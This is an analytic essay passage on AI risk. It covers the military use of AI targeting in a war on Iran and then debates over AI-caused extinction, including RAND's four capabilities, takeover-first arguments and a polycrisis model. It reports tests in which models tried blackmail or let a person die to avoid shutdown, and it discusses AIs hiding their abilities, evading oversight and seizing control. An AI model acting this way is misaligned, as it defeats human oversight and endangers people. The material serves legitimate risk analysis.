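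The military's use of AI somewhere in the process is fairly well established, but it is much harder to show that the children would not have died without it. The public evidence suggests that the wrong data came from old intelligence, and no published evidence shows that an AI misread a picture or invented a military site. If AI caused the deaths, it most likely did so by speeding up the campaign.

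That argument depends on what the United States would have done without Maven. The compound was a fixed site, apparently on an existing list, and it belonged to a force that Trump wanted destroyed, so planners might still have struck it on the first morning. But a slower campaign might have hit only a few hundred targets that day and left the compound for later. Even a day's delay could have saved most of the children, because Iran closed its schools after the attack began.

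Someone would also have to show that people with more time would have noticed the mistake. The report that staff ignored warnings for "expediency" suggests that hurry mattered, but AI was not the only reason for the hurry. Bloomberg reported in September that Trump had asked for an overwhelming air assault only days before the war, which shortened the time for compiling targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* adds that officials had reportedly put hundreds of new sites on lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. An order to hurry can lead people to skip checks whatever software they use, but the armed forces might have been unable to carry out that order without software that could prepare so many targets. AI probably contributed to the deaths in this way, but the evidence does not show that the deaths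 would have been avoided without it.

Past wars are a poor baseline because, as RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes, the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate before in its modern history. The Pentagon could get better evidence by randomly assigning trained reviewers to check old target files with either Maven or older tools. The files would include some sites that have since become schools or clinics. Half of the reviewers using each tool would have plenty of time, and the other half very little. Comparing how many civilian sites each of the four groups missed would separate the effect of the software from the effect of time pressure. The Pentagon would also need to release the wartime review time per target and the number of mistaken strikes, so that outsiders could compare the experiment with the war.

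The armed forces would be responsible for the strike even if a program had made the original error, because commanders chose the pace and the tools and were responsible for checking the targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike cannot be "boiled down to a blameless mistake", since the military had a duty to take every feasible precaution. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

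### Whether faster targeting kills more civilians

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though individual crashes get a lot of attention. People made terrible mistakes in war long before these systems existed. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 passengers. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, with little or no AI involved. A program that took over routine work, or compared every target with recent images, could leave people more time for doubtful cases. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir has begun to sell its products partly on this basis, but its marketing is not evidence that fewer civilians die.

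The opposing argument is that armed forces use the time they save to hit more targets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a war without AI involves 4,000 strikes and that two in every 1,000 hit the wrong place, making eight mistakes. If AI halves the error rate, there are four mistakes if the number of strikes stays the same, but 13 if it rises to 13,000. Whether AI saves civilians therefore depends on how many strikes it adds as well as how accurate it is.

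The war on Iran gives little support to the hope that a faster campaign could save lives by ending a war sooner. Cooper said that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. By July he had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Feldstein thinks that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. One war cannot settle whether faster campaigns save lives, and nobody knows how long this one would have lasted with fewer strikes.

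There is also little public evidence on accuracy. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* cites unnamed reports that Maven classifies about 60 per cent of targets correctly, compared with 84 per cent for experienced analysts. These figures apparently measure the classification of possible targets before people check them, not the share of strikes that hit legitimate targets. They also do little to explain Minab, where the main problem seems to have been an old record.

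Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it only copies what the military already does. Feldstein adds that a design flaw can have outsized effects when one system does so much of the work. A flaw in shared software can affect every target it handles, while the mistakes of individual analysts are likely to vary.

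If 1 per cent of 13,000 strikes hit the wrong building and each of those strikes killed 156 people, about 20,000 people would die. That death toll per strike is an extreme assumption, because Minab was the deadliest reported strike of the war and most mistaken strikes would kill far fewer. This total would still be far below the millions in Amodei's warning about terrorism, but a state could cause 20,000 deaths without intending to kill any civilians, and without AI that gave it any new kind of weapon.

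Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He says armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so suppliers do not build them. One such feature could block approval of a target until someone had examined a recent picture of it. In Minab, that might have forced staff to deal with the old record instead of ignoring the alerts. It would also slow approvals, and commanders value these systems mainly for their speed.

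## Could AI cause human extinction? The RAND study and its critics

In the war on Iran, people decided to attack and used AI to do it faster. A more extreme warning is that AI itself could attack and kill everyone. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger meant the next ten years without proper safeguards, and considered the current risk low.

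Other people's estimates often refer to something other than extinction. Axios points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent is for a catastrophic outcome, which might leave most people alive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has said 10 to 20 per cent, but also that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Three researchers at RAND asked how an AI could kill everybody, without estimating the probability.

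### The search for one convincing scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The three researchers then tried to disprove it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer explains that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any attacker to kill them all. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to. Neither the collapse of civilisation nor the death of nearly everyone counted as success.

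This design makes a vague fear testable, because a single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. But if the team finds no such scenario in three areas, the hypothesis could still be false, because there may be one in a fourth. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that only might kill everyone does not refute it. AI companies, by contrast, treat that kind of uncertainty as a reason for safeguards.

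The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate on a large scale). Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and Vermeer writes that some people would survive even if an AI launched every one. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

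The team found pathogens harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. It could not determine whether they were likely to cause it, but could not rule it out. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, a disease would have to kill 99.99994 per cent to leave only 5,000. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves when they heard what was happening.

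Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team thought people could survive faster ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But they concluded that a deliberate effort to heat the planet could make it uninhabitable, and called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". However, they could not say what AI would contribute to such an effort, which would require a great deal of industry and would have to escape international monitoring.

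The hypothesis therefore narrowly survived. One scenario failed as a route to extinction, another remained open, and the third described a real physical danger in which AI had no clear part. Vermeer's summary, that killing everyone would be very hard but is not completely out of the question, is fair. The study does not prove that AI cannot cause extinction.

### Four capabilities

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. Three correspond to requirements that a human attacker must also meet.

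| What the AI would need | Matching requirements | Why extinction is more demanding than an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | Intent | The aim has to last until no survivors are left |
| Control of key physical systems | Hands-on skill, materials and equipment, delivery | The effects have to reach the whole planet |
| The ability to win human help and stay hidden | Organisation, failure of defences | Many people have to help without realising the purpose |
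| The ability to continue without people | None | Power, computers and repairs have to outlast the people who provide them |

The four capabilities do not include knowledge, presumably because the team assumed that an AI able to do the rest would have it. The last capability has no match among the seven requirements because a terrorist attack can succeed without anyone running power stations afterwards. An AI that killed most people would still have to find and kill the survivors, and according to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before it had done so.

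Operating without human workers is probably the capability that AI is furthest from having. A model can write a persuasive message today, but it cannot mine metal, make computer chips and repair its own electricity supply without people. This dependence gives an AI with any long-term goal a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until it can replace them.

Physical control may be less distant. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, but adds that existing good practice could reduce the danger. RAND researchers have also run an exercise in which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Such an exercise can show how officials might respond, but it assumes that the AI has gained control, so it is not evidence that an AI could.

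Vermeer's team may have defined the first capability too narrowly. People have driven many species to extinction without wanting to, often by taking over their habitats. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently powerful AI would similarly kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own goals. Such an AI would not need to want to kill people, but it would need even more control over the physical world, because it would have to take over or ruin practically all the places where people can live.

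### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which warns of such dangers, thinks the RAND team overlooked an easier route to extinction, in which an AI takes control of the world first. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that those who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, "by any means and over any timespan".

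If this is right, several of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. An AI that governed openly would not have to hide its activities, though it might still hide its ultimate aim. It could order people to build the power stations, factories and robots that would eventually let it operate without human help. The main obstacle would then be gaining and keeping control, which the RAND study did not examine.

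The example of Rotterdam supports less than the Observatory suggests. A large German army had already invaded the Netherlands, so the bombing added to a military defeat that was well under way. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians to German bombing in 1940 and 1941 and did not surrender. The Dutch could also expect most of them to live, a reason to give in that people would not have if they believed an AI meant to kill them all.

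Being in no hurry helps an AI only if it stays in control. Suppose, for illustration, that people have a 2 per cent chance each year of taking control back. The AI would then have a 36 per cent chance of still being in charge after 50 years and a 13 per cent chance after 100. Allied armies ended the German occupation of the Netherlands after five years, but a world controlled by an AI would have nobody outside to rescue it. The Observatory assumes that control would be permanent and does not explain why.

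The phrase "loss of control" adds to the confusion because it covers everything from a brief emergency to permanent rule by machines. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which RAND published two months after the extinction study, defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report is about how to respond to such an emergency, which makes sense only if people can regain control. An incident of this kind would be a serious warning, but it would not show that an AI could rule the world for decades.

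### Methods that nobody can list

The Observatory also complains that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an analogy in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that nobody weaker than the chess program Stockfish can predict its moves, but anyone can predict that it will win. Similarly, people may have good reason to expect that an AI far more intelligent than they are would defeat them, even if they can't say how.

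The argument is a fair criticism of the RAND method. If three researchers cannot think of a way to kill everyone, that is only weak evidence that an attacker that reasons much better than they do could not. Such an attacker might use technology that has not been invented yet, which a list of known methods would leave out.

But people trust Stockfish to win because they have watched it and similar programs beat human players repeatedly. No such record exists for an AI trying to take over the world. Both sides in chess also start with equal pieces, and even the best program will lose if it starts with too few. An AI would start without a body, an army or any legal authority. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence", even though its writer would bet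 everything on the best program against all the world's grandmasters together. Intelligence helps an attacker use what it has, but the two sides in this debate disagree about how far that can make up for a poor starting position.

The argument also makes the claim very hard to test, because whenever an expert shows that one method would fail, a believer can say that the AI would find another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that a theory about future superintelligent AI is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They have an interest in the dispute, since critics say their company's work on AI will destroy the world. Their objection is still sound, and it applies to an AI's motives as well as its methods.

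Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence about motives, such as a model that tried blackmail in a test and others that chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. They take this behaviour as a sign that AIs have strange goals that only partly overlap with being helpful. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are typically human, and that most chatbots behave well most of the time. Both sides can explain this behaviour, so it does little to settle the argument. Even if an AI's motives were human, they could still be dangerous, as Shoko Asahara's were.

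The two sides also disagree about whether people would get a second chance to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that safety methods have to work on the first AI able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become powerful gradually. They compare AI at an intermediate stage to Microsoft, which no government could easily shut down but which could not take over the world either. People could observe and correct problems during that stage. This expectation is reasonable if AIs reveal their faults while they are still weak, but less so if an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

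A claim can be true even if nobody can test it in advance. But someone who argues that an AI would use unknown methods cannot say which defences would work against them, which leaves only the decision about whether to build the AI at all. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that writing about a sudden loss of control produces few concrete scenarios or risk models, because the debate concentrates on preventing superintelligence or giving it the right goals. In the paper's example, only one event comes between the arrival of a superintelligent AI and human extinction.

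### Testing for capabilities instead

Nobody can test a plan that nobody has thought of, but most of RAND's four capabilities would matter whatever method an AI chose. Researchers can test whether a model can carry out a secret task while people or other programs watch it, or whether it can persuade volunteers to do something against their interests. They can also check, without using AI, how long a power station and a data centre would run with no staff. The Observatory criticises the study but praises the RAND team for concentrating on AI's capabilities instead of its possible goals.

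Most leading developers now test new models for abilities relevant to loss of control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although experts disagree about which combination would be dangerous. Axios lists several abilities that would have to improve a great deal before AI could cause humanity to lose control, including long-term planning without supervision, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. It cites the safety report's finding that existing systems could not cause such a loss of control. The safety report came out in February, so its finding does not cover the stronger models that companies have released since.

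People who think AI could cause extinction by some unknown method should still be able to accept tests like these. Suppose someone predicts that an AI will be able to take over the world by 2030. It would be surprising if, in 2029, no AI could keep a small business running for six months or deceive a watchful supervisor for a week. Repeated failures at such tasks should lead that person to lower their estimate of the risk, and sceptics would have to raise theirs if AIs succeeded.

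The answer has two weaknesses. The RAND team worked out the four capabilities from three familiar kinds of disaster, so an unfamiliar method might not need all of them. For instance, an AI with enough human followers might not need to control machines directly. The tests also become less reliable as models improve at deception, because a model that can hide its actions may be able to hide its abilities too.

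### Extinction and mass death

A plan that killed 8 billion people would fail RAND's test if the survivors could rebuild. The table uses a world population of 8.2 billion to show how far an ordinary disaster falls short of extinction.

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 8.2 billion |
| 10% | 820 million | 7.4 billion |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
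| 99% | 8.1 billion | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 8.2 billion | 820,000 |

The share in the first row happens to be about the share of the Dutch population that died in Rotterdam. An attack that killed that proportion of humanity would be many thousands of times as deadly as Aum Shinrikyo's. The RAND study is about outcomes worse than those in the last row, in which hardly anybody survives. Its finding that nuclear war would not cause extinction therefore does not show that an AI-assisted nuclear war is unlikely or that few people would die in one.

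Mass death is also easier to bring about than extinction. An attacker who wanted to kill a billion people would not need to want everyone dead or to carry on after society collapsed. The AI might have no harmful aim. According to the Observatory, the RAND report treats as serious risks both that AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons by deceiving the people who have authority over them and that it could do so by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. A government that used the four capabilities as a checklist for every kind of catastrophe could overlook both risks, because neither requires an AI that can manage without people.

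A catastrophe that leaves survivors could still lead to extinction later. The Sociable quotes the report's warning that a small surviving population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe", so it could be wiped out by something the original population would have overcome. The team also recognised that a capable attacker might combine several methods. The study judged each method largely on its own, so it may have somewhat overstated how hard it would be to cause extinction.

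Humanity could also permanently lose control, which may involve few deaths. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses extinction and permanent disempowerment separately. Philosophers often call both existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential. A lasting worldwide dictatorship would qualify, but a war that killed a billion people might not if civilisation recovered. A forecast of existential catastrophe therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for the chance of mass death.

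These distinctions affect what governments should do. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on chemicals that heat the planet, better surveillance for epidemics and more research on AI safety. Most of these measures would also reduce the danger of mass death from human attackers. The Observatory calls the study's approach "wait and see", which is unfair to those recommendations. But the measures would do little against an AI that already controlled the governments carrying them out.

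### Many harms instead of one attacker

RAND and the Observatory both imagine an AI that acts deliberately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require such an AI. He asks whether things could still go disastrously wrong if power remains divided among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for people to understand, and no AI has limitless ambitions.

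In his model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of dangerous weapons. These harms will make one another worse, so that together they do much more damage than they would separately, possibly enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about interaction. Let H(A) be the damage from one harm alone and H(B) the damage from another. The claim is that:

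H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic alone would kill 100,000 people and a cyberattack on hospitals alone would kill 1,000. If the two happened together, patients would have nowhere to go and the total death toll might be 250,000. The interaction would account for 149,000 of those deaths, more than the 101,000 the two events would have caused separately.

Bales suggests this could happen because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves from many problems, so they may feel little pressure to solve them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree that a problem exists.

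He sees three routes from there to catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could lead institutions to hand more and more decisions to AI, until people no longer had much influence over their own societies. Or an AI could seize power from a society that was too weak and divided to resist.

The model changes how the seven requirements apply. The first two routes do not require anyone to intend a catastrophe. Defences are usually the last obstacle an attacker faces, but in a polycrisis they fail because of everything else that has gone wrong. If one harm made several others more likely, multiplying the probabilities of separate steps would badly underestimate the danger.

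Bales's work also bears on the disagreement between RAND and the Observatory. If people had already put an AI in charge of power supplies, armies and government offices for convenience, it would not have to seize them. It would already have RAND's capabilities of physical control and human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI too much.

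Bales acknowledges that this is speculative. He does not argue that a catastrophe is likely, and he sets aside the ways AI could strengthen defences. Interactions can also reduce harm. He notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents others, and the July attacks on American water systems led to quick warnings across the industry. Counting only the harmful interactions can make almost any list of problems add up to disaster. The first two routes also end in oppression or powerlessness, so they support claims about humanity's future better than claims about mass death.

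Parts of the model are easier to test than an argument from unknown methods, because societies already suffer several emergencies at once. Researchers could compare deaths from cyberattacks on hospitals during epidemics with deaths from similar attacks at other times. They could also examine whether countries with high unemployment or little trust in public information recover more slowly from the same kind of disaster. If the harms mostly added up without making one another worse, the model would be much less convincing. Bales suggests that governments should try to prevent extreme concentrations of power and protect society's ability to respond to problems together. That ability would also help against a human attacker or a natural epidemic, so it is worth protecting even if the catastrophe he describes is very unlikely.
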